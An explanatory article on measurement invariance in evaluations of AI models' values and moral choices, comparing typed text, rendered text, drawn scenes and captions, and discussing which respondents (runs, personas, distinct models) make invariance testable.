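# Measurement invariance of AI value evaluations across text and images

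## Value scores, presentation formats and what invariance means

A test or questionnaire has measurement invariance across two conditions when answers relate to the underlying attribute in the same way in both. Psychologists developed the idea for comparing groups of people, such as speakers of two languages who fill in translations of the same survey. It now also matters for AI, because evaluators ask models about values and moral choices in text, in images and in mixtures of the two, and readers often treat the resulting scores as interchangeable.

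The models discussed here are multimodal, meaning they accept more than one kind of input. Those that take text and images and answer in text are also called vision-language models. In many of them, a vision encoder turns an image into a series of numerical vectors, and a language model processes those vectors together with the words of the prompt. A typed sentence and a photograph of the same sentence are therefore processed differently before they reach the language model, and testing is needed to find out whether they lead to the same answer.

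### What a value evaluation asks

Many value evaluations borrow their questions from survey research. The World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started in 1981, has interviewed people in more than 120 societies. One item in the World Values Survey questionnaire for 2017–2021 concerns a woman who earns more money than her husband. Respondents say how far they agree that this is "almost certain to cause problems", on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". (An item is one question or choice in an evaluation, whatever form it takes.)

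An evaluator can ask a model for its own answer or for the answer typical of a given country. *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach, with 224 items and 13 countries. It kept the country and the question in writing, and in one condition it replaced the two opposite answers with a pair of images. On an item about wives who earn more than their husbands, asked about Brazil, Google's model Gemma chose "disagree" from the written answers. From the images, it chose the one that stood for "agree", which showed a couple in visible tension. By itself, the reversal could mean either that the images changed the model's judgement of Brazil or that they made the question somewhat different.

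Moral dilemmas are the other common material. In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone takes an action that kills someone else. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built a generator that produces such dilemmas as written descriptions and as scenes in the style of a sandbox video game. The model answers yes or no to whether the action should be taken. In one part of the study, they varied the stakes from one life saved for every ten lost to ten saved for every one lost. A steeper rise in the share of yes answers across that range indicates that the numbers of lives saved and lost have a stronger effect on the model's answers.

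Presentation format matters because many models now act on images as well as typed text. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes a loop in which the user's software sends the model a screenshot of a desktop and the model replies with clicks and keystrokes. The model therefore receives every email or web page on that desktop as an image. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a vision-language model that enables robots to understand the physical world and plan tasks lasting several minutes. eWeek's *Google’s New Gemini AI Model Helps Robots Think in the Real World* mentions that these robots use camera feeds from overhead and from the robot's wrist. Wang and colleagues note that evaluations of cultural values in language models remain almost entirely text-only, and Yang and colleagues suspect that safety training has also concentrated on language. So most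 of the evidence about what models value comes from text, even though a growing share of their work reaches them in other formats.

### The formats

A format is the way in which an evaluator presents an item. Suppose the item asks how willing the model would be to help a stranger who has spilled a bag of shopping. The evaluator has at least five ways to put it:

- Native text: the model receives the question as ordinary typed characters.
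- Rendered text: the model receives an image of the same words, as in a screenshot.
- Depicted scene: a drawing or photograph shows the stranger and the spilled shopping, and the prompt only requests an answer on the scale.
- Caption: the model receives a written description of that scene in place of the image.
- Mixture: the item combines formats, for instance a typed question with pictured answers, or a scene with the question printed on it.

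A spoken question would be a further format, and the definitions below would apply to it unchanged.

Published comparisons of text with images tend to compare text with a mixture of the two. In the ValueGround experiment, the question stays in typed text and only the answers become pictures. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the images contain both the scene and the words of the dilemma. That study also has a caption condition, in which the model describes the scene and transcribes the words, then decides from its own description and transcript without the image. This condition is useful because it adds the detail of the scene while removing the picture, but it still includes the dilemma's wording, so it differs from a description of the scene alone.

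### From answers to a latent variable

An evaluator usually includes an item about spilled shopping as evidence of something more general, such as willingness to help strangers. Psychologists call the attribute that a set of items is meant to measure the construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the analyst uses the answers to estimate a latent variable, which stands in for the construct in the statistical model. *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) distinguishes the two. Respondents can receive scores on a latent variable, which is a mathematical quantity, but not on a construct, which is a theoretical idea that gets its meaning from its relations to other ideas. Statistical methods can show at most that two formats yield equivalent latent variables. The analyst needs further argument to show that the latent variable represents willingness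 to help strangers.

The usual model connects the two levels with a straight line:

answer = intercept + loading × latent variable + error

or, in symbols, y = τ + λη + ε. The latent variable η (eta) belongs to the respondent. The intercept τ (tau) and the loading λ (lambda) belong to the item: τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and λ is the amount by which the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit. The error ε (epsilon) averages zero and covers everything else that moves an answer up or down.

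An invented example will make this concrete. Four items ask how willing the respondent would be to do the following, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"):

1. Help a stranger pick up spilled shopping.
2. Show a lost stranger the way.
3. Lend a phone to a stranger whose battery is dead.
4. Pay the bus fare of a stranger who has lost a wallet.

The respondents are AI models, whose willingness η has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In native text, the expected answer to each of the four items is 3.0 + 0.8η. The expected answer is therefore 3.0 for a model of average willingness, 3.8 for a model one standard deviation above average, and 2.2 for a model one standard deviation below. This linear formula is an approximation, since it reaches the top of the scale, 5.0, at η = 2.5, but it is adequate for most respondents.

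### Meredith's definition

The standard definition of measurement invariance comes from the psychologist William Meredith, who credited it to earlier work by Gideon Mellenbergh. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, considered a set of observed scores, the latent variable behind them, and a further variable that sorts respondents into groups. The scores are invariant if, given the latent variable, their distribution does not depend on the group. With format f in the place of the group:

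F(y | η, f) = F(y | η)

Here F(y | η) is the probability that a respondent at level η gives an answer of y or lower. The equation requires this probability to be the same in every format, for every answer and every level of η. Meredith also proved that this is equivalent to the grouping variable giving no further information about the answer once the latent variable is known. For example, if we know that a model has η = 1, learning that it saw a drawing instead of a sentence should not change our prediction of its answer.

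Meredith had attributes such as sex, ethnicity and age in mind, but he called the precise nature of the grouping variable "immaterial", so format can be the grouping variable too. A person usually belongs to one group, whereas a single AI model can answer in every format, so its η may take one value in text and another in pictures. Wu and colleagues include the same respondents at different times among the comparisons that the method covers, and two formats resemble two occasions in that the same model answers in both.

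Meredith's definition of invariance concerns the whole distribution of answers. Suppose models with η = 1 have an expected answer of 3.8 in both formats, but their answers cluster around 4 in text and scatter from 1 to 5 in pictures. Invariance then fails, even though the averages agree.

Analysts normally build up to the definition in steps, each adding a requirement. Configural invariance means that the same items group under the same latent variables in each format. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so that one more unit of willingness raises the expected answer by 0.8 in both pictures and text. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts (or equal thresholds, for ordered answer categories), so that a model with η = 0 has an expected answer of 3.0 in both formats. Wu and colleagues call metric and scalar invariance "weak" and "strong", and describe a further level, strict invariance,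 which adds equal error variances and would rule out the scattered answers above. Differential item functioning concerns single items that fail these requirements while the others meet them.

### Four claims that sound alike

A claim that a model's values are "consistent across text and images" may mean that the model gives the same answers in both formats, that the average level is the same, that a set of models ranks in the same order, or that the answers to each item have the same relation to the latent variable. Only the last of these is measurement invariance.

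The table shows how much the claims differ for three models from the example, A (η = 1), B (η = 0) and C (η = −1). It gives their expected answers in text, and then in pictures under four different assumptions about how pictures affect the answers. All four items behave alike, so the table gives one number per model in each case.

| Condition | A | B | C | Average | Same ranking as text? | Same meaning as text? |
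|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: 3.0 + 0.8η | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | | |
| Pictures: items unchanged, A's η falls to −0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | No | Yes |
| Pictures: intercept falls to 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| Pictures: loading falls to 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| Pictures: intercept rises to 3.4, every η falls by 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | Yes | No |

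The items still work as before when A's willingness falls, although the result can look like a failure of measurement. A's answers drop from 3.8 to 2.6, the average drops with them, and A loses first place to B. But any model at η = −0.5 has an expected answer of 2.6, whether the question is presented as text or as an image. The questionnaire has correctly detected that A is less willing to help strangers when they are shown in images. Wu and colleagues report that methodologists generally agree that invariance does not require equal means, variances or correlations of the latent variables, because those quantities describe the respondents and do not affect the relation between items and latent variable. Differences in them are often what the researcher wanted to find.

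Two formats can easily produce equal averages, on the other hand, without measuring values in the same way. With a loading of 0.4, the pictures register only half as much of the difference between any two models as the text does, but the average stays at 3.0 because the losses above the midpoint cancel the gains below it. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) criticizes on similar grounds studies that give human personality tests to language models and find human-like averages. Human averages on a five-point scale often lie near the middle; in one sample they ran from 2.89 to 3.66. A model can average near the middle without having any personality. If half the items are reverse-keyed, so that agreement indicates less of the trait, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, and averages 3. Sühr and colleagues conclude that similar averages are neither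 necessary nor sufficient for a shared trait. They compare humans with models, but the same arithmetic applies to two formats.

Rankings can also stay the same when invariance fails. A lower intercept lowers every model's score by the same amount and a lower loading brings their scores closer together, but neither changes their order. The ValueGround results show a similar pattern in real data, although the scores there are accuracies in predicting a country's survey answers, and the ranking is of countries within each model. Countries that were easier for a model with written answers tended to stay easier with pictured ones. The median rank correlation across the six models was 0.818, where 1 would mean an identical order. Yet accuracy was lower with pictures in all 78 combinations of model and country, by 12.0 percentage points on average, a drop that the correlation alone would not show.

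In the last row of the table, the pictures raise every model's answers, but every model is also less willing to help in pictures, and the two changes cancel. The answers are therefore identical to those in text even though both the values and the items have changed, and no analysis of these answers alone could reveal this. The same ambiguity affects a visible change. If the expected answers to all four items fall by 0.5 in pictures, the cause could be a drop of 0.5 in every intercept or a drop of 0.625 in every model's η, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. To choose between these explanations, an evaluator needs some reason, from outside the scores, to believe that at least one picture presents the same question as its sentence.

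## When a picture and a sentence ask the same question

The reason for treating a picture and a sentence as the same item has to come from their content. Meredith's equation compares answers across two formats on the assumption that both present the same item. If the picture and the sentence are different questions, a difference between the answers is not evidence that models respond differently to images.

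Suppose an illustrator draws the stranger with the spilled shopping. The sentence doesn't say who the stranger is, but a drawing has to show somebody, and the illustrator chooses an elderly woman with a walking stick. The expected answer of a model with η = 0 rises from 3.0 to 3.4. The analyst can correctly report a higher intercept for pictures, but would be wrong to conclude that pictures make models more helpful, because a sentence about an elderly woman with a walking stick might have had the same effect.

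Statistical analysis can sometimes expose such an item if the other three drawings leave their questions unchanged, but not if the illustrator has put a frail old person in all four, because the answers then look as though the models had simply become more willing to help. Any invariance test therefore assumes that the text and image versions of each item have equivalent content, and the evaluator has to support that assumption with evidence about the items themselves. This is fairly easy when the image contains only the words of the question, harder when it is a scene with a few words attached, and hardest when a scene has to stand for an abstract opinion.

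### The same words as an image

A screenshot of a typed question contains the same words in the same order, so a person who can read both sees the same question. In *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), van Sprang, Samson and colleagues tested whether models give the same answer to both. Their benchmark, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), presents each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. Most of the questions come from established tests of academic knowledge, science and arithmetic. The researchers also generated new systems of linear equations, which could not have appeared in any model's training data.

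The images were easy to read, with black type on a white background, high resolution and no question longer than 800 characters. Each model also had to transcribe every image, and the main analysis kept only the questions whose letters and digits the model had transcribed perfectly. Across 15 models, the share of those questions that got the same answer in all three formats ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Including the misread questions hardly changed the figures, so misreading explains little of the inconsistency.

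Part of the range reflects the models' ability. Three independent guesses among four options all agree only 6.25% of the time, and two wrong answers to an open-ended problem rarely match. A weak model will therefore look inconsistent even if it treats all formats alike. But more capable models also changed their answers between formats. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in all three formats to only 39.3% of the equation problems, even though it transcribed all of them correctly and solved similar shares as text (65.3%) and as images (62.0%).

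In an extended version of the benchmark, van Sprang and colleagues rendered each question in ten ways. Changing the font moved most models' accuracy by less than two percentage points, but most models did better with coloured type than with black. At the lowest resolution, Claude Haiku 4.5's consistency fell from 76.3% to 53.6%, but its transcription accuracy also fell, from 94.3% to 57.4%. Without the transcription check, poor legibility would have been mistaken for inconsistent reasoning.

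A rendered image can also carry evidence that the model is supposed to use. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, asked 13 models factual questions and kept a question only if the model gave the same answer five times without any source. They then supplied a passage that contradicted this answer, either as text or as an image of that text, and counted how often the model followed the passage in all three attempts.

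Showing the passage as an image made some models follow it more often and others less often. On the ConflictQA dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage 32 percentage points more often when it came as an image, while the smaller of two LLaVA models followed it 15.5 points less often. GPT-4o followed image passages 11.6 points more often on ConflictQA but 7.6 points less often on the other dataset, NQ-Swap.

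To rule out misreading, Lee and colleagues had three open models transcribe the images. The transcripts scored between 98.4 and 99.97 out of 100 for overlap with the original passages. The small LLaVA model was among the three, so it could read the passages it followed less often. The check did not include Claude, but misreading would not easily explain why Claude followed passages more often.

One cause seems to be how the software prepares an image for the model. Lee and colleagues measured how much models relied on text or images, on a scale from −100 (text only) to 100 (image only). On NQ-Swap, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 9.7 with its usual preparation. When they cut and resized its images the way LLaVA does, the score dropped to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9, even though Qwen's weights and the passages' content had not changed. An evaluator who reports only that items were "shown as images"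 therefore omits a step that can reverse the result.

Both studies tested knowledge and reasoning, not values, so their percentages do not carry over to value evaluations. They do show that a model can read a question correctly and still answer it differently because it came as an image. They also suggest that value studies could use rendered text to measure the effect of format before adding pictured scenes. The typed and rendered items have identical words, so a difference between the answers comes from the format.

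### A scene with words attached

Psychologists have faced the next case with children. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard survey of personal values, describes people in words and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. Children under about ten find it too hard. Anna Döring and colleagues therefore developed the Picture-Based Value Survey for Children, which Döring (2018) describes in *Measuring children's values from around the world*. It has 20 pictures, two for each of the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory. In each picture a main character does something that expresses the value, and a short phrase such as "to help others" or "to be rich and powerful" accompanies it. (Döring calls the phrase a caption, but it names a goal and does not describe the scene, so in the terms used here the item is a mixture.)

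*Value incoherence precedes value change*, a later study with the same survey, explains that pictures make values less abstract by presenting them as concrete behaviour. The accompanying phrase then directs the child's attention to the goal behind the behaviour. For example, a drawing of someone bandaging a fallen cyclist could be about medicine or road safety, but the phrase "to help others" makes the intended goal clear.

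Döring also describes how researchers check that a picture conveys its value before they use it in a new country. They show it to a group of local children and ask what is happening, why the main character is acting that way and what is important to her. An adult from that country who knows Schwartz's theory but has never seen the pictures then reads only the children's statements and tries to reconstruct the drawing and the value. The researchers keep the picture if the reconstruction succeeds.

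In Brazil, several pictures needed changes. One, which stood for universalism (concern for all people), showed people of varied appearance holding hands. The nine Brazilian children in the group, who were used to a multi-ethnic society, saw a grandmother, a baby and someone in a bathrobe, all good friends, rather than people of different nationalities. The adult reader was very confident that the picture meant benevolence (concern for the people close to you). The children's rankings would not have revealed this misreading so directly, since a child who ranks the picture highly may be endorsing either value. The researchers added a globe to the drawing.

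*Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, by Döring, Schwartz and colleagues, also tested the picture survey against verbal items. The survey was given to 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries, and the oldest children also answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire. If the two surveys measure the same values, a child's picture score for one kind of value should correlate with the verbal score for that value, and more strongly than scores for different values correlate with each other. The data from Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States clearly showed this pattern. In Bulgaria and New Zealand, the agreement was weaker for self-transcendence, the group of values that combines universalism and benevolence. The New Zealand sample was small, at 83 children of all ages.

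*Measuring Schwartz's values in childhood* (Cieciuch, 2012) reports a more mixed result from 167 Polish and 119 German children who completed both the picture and verbal surveys. The analysis mapped all the items, placing closely correlated ones near each other. Items for different values separated as the theory predicts, but picture items also separated from verbal items. Answers to the pictures evidently have something in common beyond the values the pictures depict. This may come from the task rather than the images, because children sort the pictures into ranks but rate the verbal portraits one at a time.

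The sorting also limits what this precedent can establish. Each child must label two pictures very important, four important, eight of medium importance, four unimportant and two not at all important. Scored from 5 down to 1, the 20 answers always add up to 60 and average 3.0. If drawings made every value seem more important than words do, the scores would not show it. The human studies therefore support the claim that captioned pictures and sentences can measure related things, but they leave open whether the two produce equally high ratings, which is usually something an evaluator of AI models wants to know.

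### An opinion turned into a scene

An artist can at least draw someone helping a fallen cyclist, but many survey items are about opinions, which have no appearance. For example, respondents to the World Values Survey agree or disagree that having children is a duty towards society. The obvious drawings are a couple with a baby for "agree" and the same couple without one for "disagree".

These drawings add many details that the question leaves out. The couple must have an age, clothes and a home, and these suggest an income and perhaps a country. Their faces must have some expression. If the parents smile and the childless couple looks glum, a model may choose the first drawing because it shows happier people. If the parents look exhausted, it may choose the second.

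The pictures also lose most of the question. A baby shows that people have had a child, but not a duty to have one, let alone a duty to society. The drawing for "disagree" is a worse match, because people who deny the duty may have four children and adore them, and people who accept it may be unable to have any. So a model that picks "disagree" in words and the family in pictures has not necessarily contradicted itself, since both choices fit the view that children are a good thing but nobody owes them to society.

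Wang and colleagues give this item as an example of one that is hard to visualise. ValueGround keeps the question as text, including the word "duty", so the images only have to represent the two answers. The images had to follow three rules. Semantic alignment requires each image to express its answer through something visible, such as an action or an arrangement of objects. Minimal contrast requires both images to share the same people, scene and style, and to differ mainly in what separates the answers. Shortcut suppression excludes readable text, flags, ticks, crosses and other marks that would give the answer away.

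To follow these rules, they have an AI model plan one scene that could suit either answer, listing what must stay fixed and what may change. An image generator draws the scene in a comic style and leaves the question unresolved. A second AI model makes two edited versions of the drawing, one for each answer, and a third reviews the pair and accepts it or sends it back. The planning step rules out several mistakes that recurred during development. One was to reduce a question about norms to the presence or absence of an object, as the baby does. Another was to shrink a long-term habit to a single momentary action.

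The rules can conflict. Wang and colleagues compared the full procedure with a simpler one that drew the two images separately from a shared plan. With GPT models, the full procedure raised an automatic judge's score for how well the pair matched from 1.18 to 1.98 out of 2, but lowered the scores for how well each image fitted its answer by 0.05 to 0.06. The researchers chose the better-controlled pairs despite this small loss of meaning, which is reasonable if they want to know what caused a change of answer.

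Human reviewers then scored each pair of images. They gave each image 0 to 2 points for how well it fit its answer, and gave the pair 0 to 2 points for how well matched the images were and 1 point if it contained no give-away marks. To be accepted, a pair needed at least 3 of the 4 points for fit and full marks for everything else. After rounds of revision, 224 of 290 candidate questions remained, each with one pair of images from GPT and another from Gemini.

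This rule is strict about control but more lenient about meaning. A pair can pass even if one image expresses its answer only partially, which the rubric describes as distinguishable but generic or incomplete. The reviewers also knew the question and both answers, so they were judging which answer an image fitted better. The Brazilian procedure was stricter because the adult reader had to identify the value from the children's descriptions alone. Reviewers who know the answers might well accept pictures of a family and a childless couple as "agree" and "disagree", but a reader given only a description of those pictures seems unlikely to identify a duty towards society.

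The benchmark also omits opinions that nobody could draw under these rules. Wang and colleagues note that it covers only the value contrasts that suit this treatment, so its comparison of text with pictures applies to a narrower range of opinions than the original written survey covers.

### Controls

No single check can establish that a picture and a sentence present the same question, but researchers can rule out the main alternatives one at a time.

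- Transcription check: if an image contains words, the model transcribes them in a separate request, and the analyst repeats the analysis without the items that it misread.
- Caption condition: suppose the shopping item yields 3.0 as a sentence, 3.4 as a caption that mentions the elderly woman, and 3.5 as a drawing. Then 0.4 of the rise comes from what the illustrator added and 0.1 from the image itself, provided that the caption omits nothing important.
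- Matching check: the model receives the two written answers and the two images, and pairs them up. ValueGround includes this check, with the images in random order and no country named. A model that fails cannot be using the images as intended. A model that passes can tell them apart, though it may still miss part of their meaning.
- Several pictures per item: three drawings that yield 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 have the same average as three that yield 2.8, 3.5 and 4.2. In the latter case, the choice of drawing matters more than the change from a sentence at 3.0 to pictures.
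- Baseline within one format: the evaluator measures how far answers move when the format stays the same and something unimportant changes.

In the caption condition, it matters who writes the description. In the study of moral dilemmas by Yang and colleagues, the model describes the scene itself, so the caption omits anything the model overlooks in the image. Writing before answering can also change the answer. When van Sprang and colleagues told models to transcribe an image and then solve the problem, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 percentage points on the equations and lost 3.5 on a test of academic knowledge. A description written by a person avoids both problems, but it includes only what that person thought worth mentioning.

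The baseline can change how all the other results are interpreted. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) provides one for moral choices. It uses 60 distractors, half short texts and half images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. The texts describe things like a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The images show scenery, a wall or garbage, and none contains people or animals. The distractors should not alter what is right in the dilemma that follows. To weaken any connection further, the researchers put "Later" between a distractor text and the dilemma.

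Each dilemma offered two actions, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each, averaged over both orders of the options. In 680 ambiguous dilemmas, where either action breaks some moral rule, distractor texts moved this probability by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and distractor images moved it by 7 to 17 points. Even in dilemmas with one obviously better action, unpleasant texts lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing that action by almost 30 points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

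Suppose an evaluator replaces written dilemmas with drawn ones, and the probabilities move by 12 points on average. If placing a photograph of a wall or a heap of garbage before the written version moves them about as far, the evaluator has no evidence yet that the depicted content matters.

The averages from Shaw and colleagues ignore direction, so comparing them with a figure that includes direction is misleading. If one dilemma moves up by 10 points and another moves down by 10, the average size of the movement is 10 points but the net change is zero. An evaluator who finds a net change of 8 points between formats should compare it with the net change that distractors cause, which may be much smaller than 7 to 17 points.

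These figures also depend on the models tested. Most of the models Shaw and colleagues tested were small, with 3 to 11 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-4.1, shifted its answers less than the others and was left out of the image experiment. Newer and larger models may answer more consistently, so an evaluator needs a baseline from the same models and items as the main comparison. Rewording the sentences and redrawing the pictures will provide most of that baseline, and placing an irrelevant image before the typed question will show how much the presence of any image changes the answers.

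## Who the respondents are when AI models answer a questionnaire

Even with perfectly matched sentences and pictures, an evaluator can test invariance only if the respondents differ in the attribute. Analysts estimate loadings from how answers to different items rise and fall together across respondents. In the example about helping strangers, every loading is 0.8 and η has a variance of 1, so any two items have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64. If every respondent had the same η, the covariance would be zero, and analysts could not estimate the loadings however many answers they collected.

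In a human survey, each respondent is a person. With AI, an evaluator can treat each model, each persona given to one model, or each run of one model on the same questions as a respondent. Statistical software can analyze answers from any of these, but the answers vary for different reasons in each case and so support different conclusions.

### Repeated runs of one model

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) used this variation to build samples as large as a human one. Each of three GPT models answered two personality questionnaires 401 times, at temperatures between 0 and 1.

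One of the models gave the same answer every time to several items, so its answers could not be put through factor analysis, which looks for latent variables that explain the correlations between items. The other two models' answers to the second questionnaire, about dark traits such as sadism, had too little in common to analyse. On the first questionnaire, which covers six broad traits, the expected structure yielded impossible correlations above 1 for one model and no solution for the other. A search for any other structure produced mostly arbitrary factors, the first of which consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Peereboom and colleagues concluded that the questionnaires do not measure the same traits in these models as in people, and that the models may not have such traits.

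The design cannot show that the traits are absent. If a model has one fixed disposition, η is the same in every run and the answers differ only by sampling noise, so no factor would appear even if the questionnaire measured that disposition perfectly. Peereboom and colleagues recognised this. They assumed that a model resembles a population, and noted that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. Any correlations across runs may also come from something other than traits, because the prompt contained the whole questionnaire and a chance answer early in a run could influence later ones.

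Repeated runs show how reliably one model answers and whether its average changes with format. Suppose a model averages 3.0 over 50 text runs and 3.5 over 50 picture runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each format. The difference is five times its standard error of 0.1, so the format clearly matters for this model. The result doesn't extend to other models, and it gives no information about loadings. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, classifies comparisons of runs across prompt variants as tests of reliability and stability, and warns against analysing one model's responses as if they came from independent participants.

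### Personas

Personas' answers vary plenty, but much of the variation comes from the personas' descriptions. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from the recorded attributes of one person in the European Social Survey, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as those people. The attributes explained only 0.192 of the variance in the people's own answers. The variance they explained in the personas' answers, divided by the same total human variance, was 0.617 with Gemini and 0.468 with GPT-5-mini. The human answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, compared with about five for the personas' answers.

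The personas' answers also correlated more strongly with the typical answer for a profile (0.59 and 0.55) than with the actual person's answer (0.28 and 0.26). Running the same persona again added only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the attributes leave unexplained.

A factor found among personas may therefore reflect what the model has learned about which opinions go together in people. An evaluator can use personas to test whether a model attributes the same opinions to people when the answers are pictures, much as ValueGround does with countries. But a model might portray generous and selfish characters equally well in text and pictures, and still give less helpful answers with pictures than with text when it answers for itself.

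Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested personas for measurement invariance against the people they were built from. Four models (Qwen 3.5 Plus, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it) answered two questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits. The 44-item questionnaire used data from 2,058 Americans, and the 60-item questionnaire used data from 702 people surveyed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models answered each questionnaire under seven text-only input conditions, ranging from demographics alone to a full set of psychological measures and other responses.

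Zhang and Ma used networks instead of latent variables. Two items in a network are linked if their answers remain correlated after controlling for all the other items. An algorithm divides each network into communities of closely linked items. Configural invariance means that the human and persona networks have the same communities, if necessary after removing items that the algorithm can't reliably assign to one. An item's network loading is the total strength of its links within its community. To test for metric invariance, the researchers checked whether the loadings differed between humans and personas by more than they would if the answers were shuffled between the two groups.

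On the 44-item questionnaire, Gemma reproduced the expected five communities in all seven conditions, gpt-oss in four, DeepSeek in three and Qwen in one. No comparison between personas and people reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had different loadings, and the personas' loadings were often stronger, as one would expect if answers based on a short description correlate more strongly than answers based on a real personality. On the 60-item questionnaire, fewer than half of the items had different loadings, but even the human answers did not divide cleanly into five traits.

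Zhang and Ma also compared each model with itself across input conditions, which is closer to a comparison of formats. On the shorter questionnaire, the five communities generally persisted when the input changed, except with gpt-oss.

Zhang and Ma did not test intercepts. They argue that intercepts and residual variances would differ automatically because personas' answers vary less than people's. This overstates the problem. If every η in the example halves, model A's expected answer falls from 3.8 to 3.4 and model C's rises from 2.2 to 2.6, but both still follow 3.0 + 0.8η, so invariance holds. The network method also can't detect a uniform shift between formats, because it uses correlations, which stay the same if pictures raise every answer by half a point.

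Researchers can also create more varied respondents by training models. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) added small trained components to two open models so that a person's Big Five scores steer the answers. On items left out of training, the resulting factors had a congruence of about 0.85 with the human ones (1 means identical patterns of loadings), roughly double that of prompted personas. However, they took the correlations between the five traits from human data, so part of the structure was built in.

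In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), the respondents were 73 to 89 variants of each of three base models, some prompted and others fine-tuned. Three factors appeared in all three populations, with congruence of at least 0.92. Fine-tuning changes the model itself rather than only assigning it a role, as a prompt does, so the fine-tuned variants are closer to a population with different dispositions. But the researchers chose which traits to alter, and other interventions might produce different factors.

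### Distinct models

When each respondent is a different model, the variance comes from differences in training, size and design. A sample of different models is the natural population for claims about the values of AI models, as long as the evaluator averages each model's runs into one row. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports results from 25 models by 17 developers, each given 300 items about typical AI behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, 30 times. The five factors that emerged were almost the same in the first 15 runs as in the last 15 (congruence of at least 0.957).

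Because both halves came from the same 25 models, that agreement shows that these models answer consistently, but not that another 25 would yield the same factors. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, most items stayed on their factors, but the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. A strict confirmatory model also fitted poorly. Its fit index was 0.528, and analysts usually look for at least 0.90.

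Contreras wrote some items as direct statements and others as scenarios with four options. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067, although all the items were typed text and targeted the same behaviours. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model's rank in one format predicts its rank in another.

Models may also differ mainly in something other than the attribute of interest. *CogBattery* (2026) gave cognitive tasks to 54 models, and the largest component of their scores correlated at 0.797 with the logarithm of parameter count. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) found that one component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between 50 models across 45 questionnaires, which suggests a response bias common to many of them. If larger models also interpret drawings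 better, picture items could correlate because of model size even if they didn't measure a common value. An evaluator can reduce this risk by including only models that pass the matching check.

### One sample, two forms

Psychologists often compare formats with multi-group analysis. The analyst fits the measurement model to both groups, adds the requirements for each level of invariance in turn and checks how much the fit worsens. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* applies this method to a questionnaire on tobacco dependence. *The Multimedia Piers-Harris Children's Self-Concept Scale 2* applies it to a questionnaire for children and reports configural, metric and scalar invariance between the multimedia and paper versions.

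Standard multi-group analysis assumes that the groups contain different respondents. If the same 30 models answer in both text and pictures, the analysis would treat them as 60. It would also ignore the correlation between each model's two results, which makes a change harder to detect. Suppose η has a standard deviation of 1 in each format and correlates at 0.9 between them. With two separate samples of 30, the average change in η has a standard error of √(2/30) = 0.26, too large to distinguish a drop of 0.2 from noise. With 30 pairs, the standard error is √(2 × 0.1/30) = 0.08, small enough to detect the same drop.

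The appropriate model treats the formats as two forms of a questionnaire completed by a single group. Psychologists already use this design when people answer the same questions twice. In *Examining the Factor Structure of the 39-Item and 15-Item Versions*, for example, the researchers analysed answers to a mindfulness questionnaire from before and after therapy in one model. For item i, in text (T) and pictures (P):

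yᵢT = τᵢT + λᵢT ηT + εᵢT

yᵢP = τᵢP + λᵢP ηP + εᵢP

The statistical model lets ηT correlate with ηP, and the residual εᵢT correlate with εᵢP for the same item. Lending a phone, for instance, involves privacy as well as kindness, so an AI model that is unusually protective of privacy will answer that item lower than its η predicts in both formats. If the analyst assumes that these residuals are unrelated, the estimated correlation between ηT and ηP will typically be inflated.

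*Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* describes correlated residuals as common practice, but they are optional. *Measurement invariance of the depressive symptoms scale during adolescence* omitted them because they would not have improved the fit. For ordered answer categories, *Chop and Change* shows an equivalent approach that adds a small latent variable for each pair of matching items.

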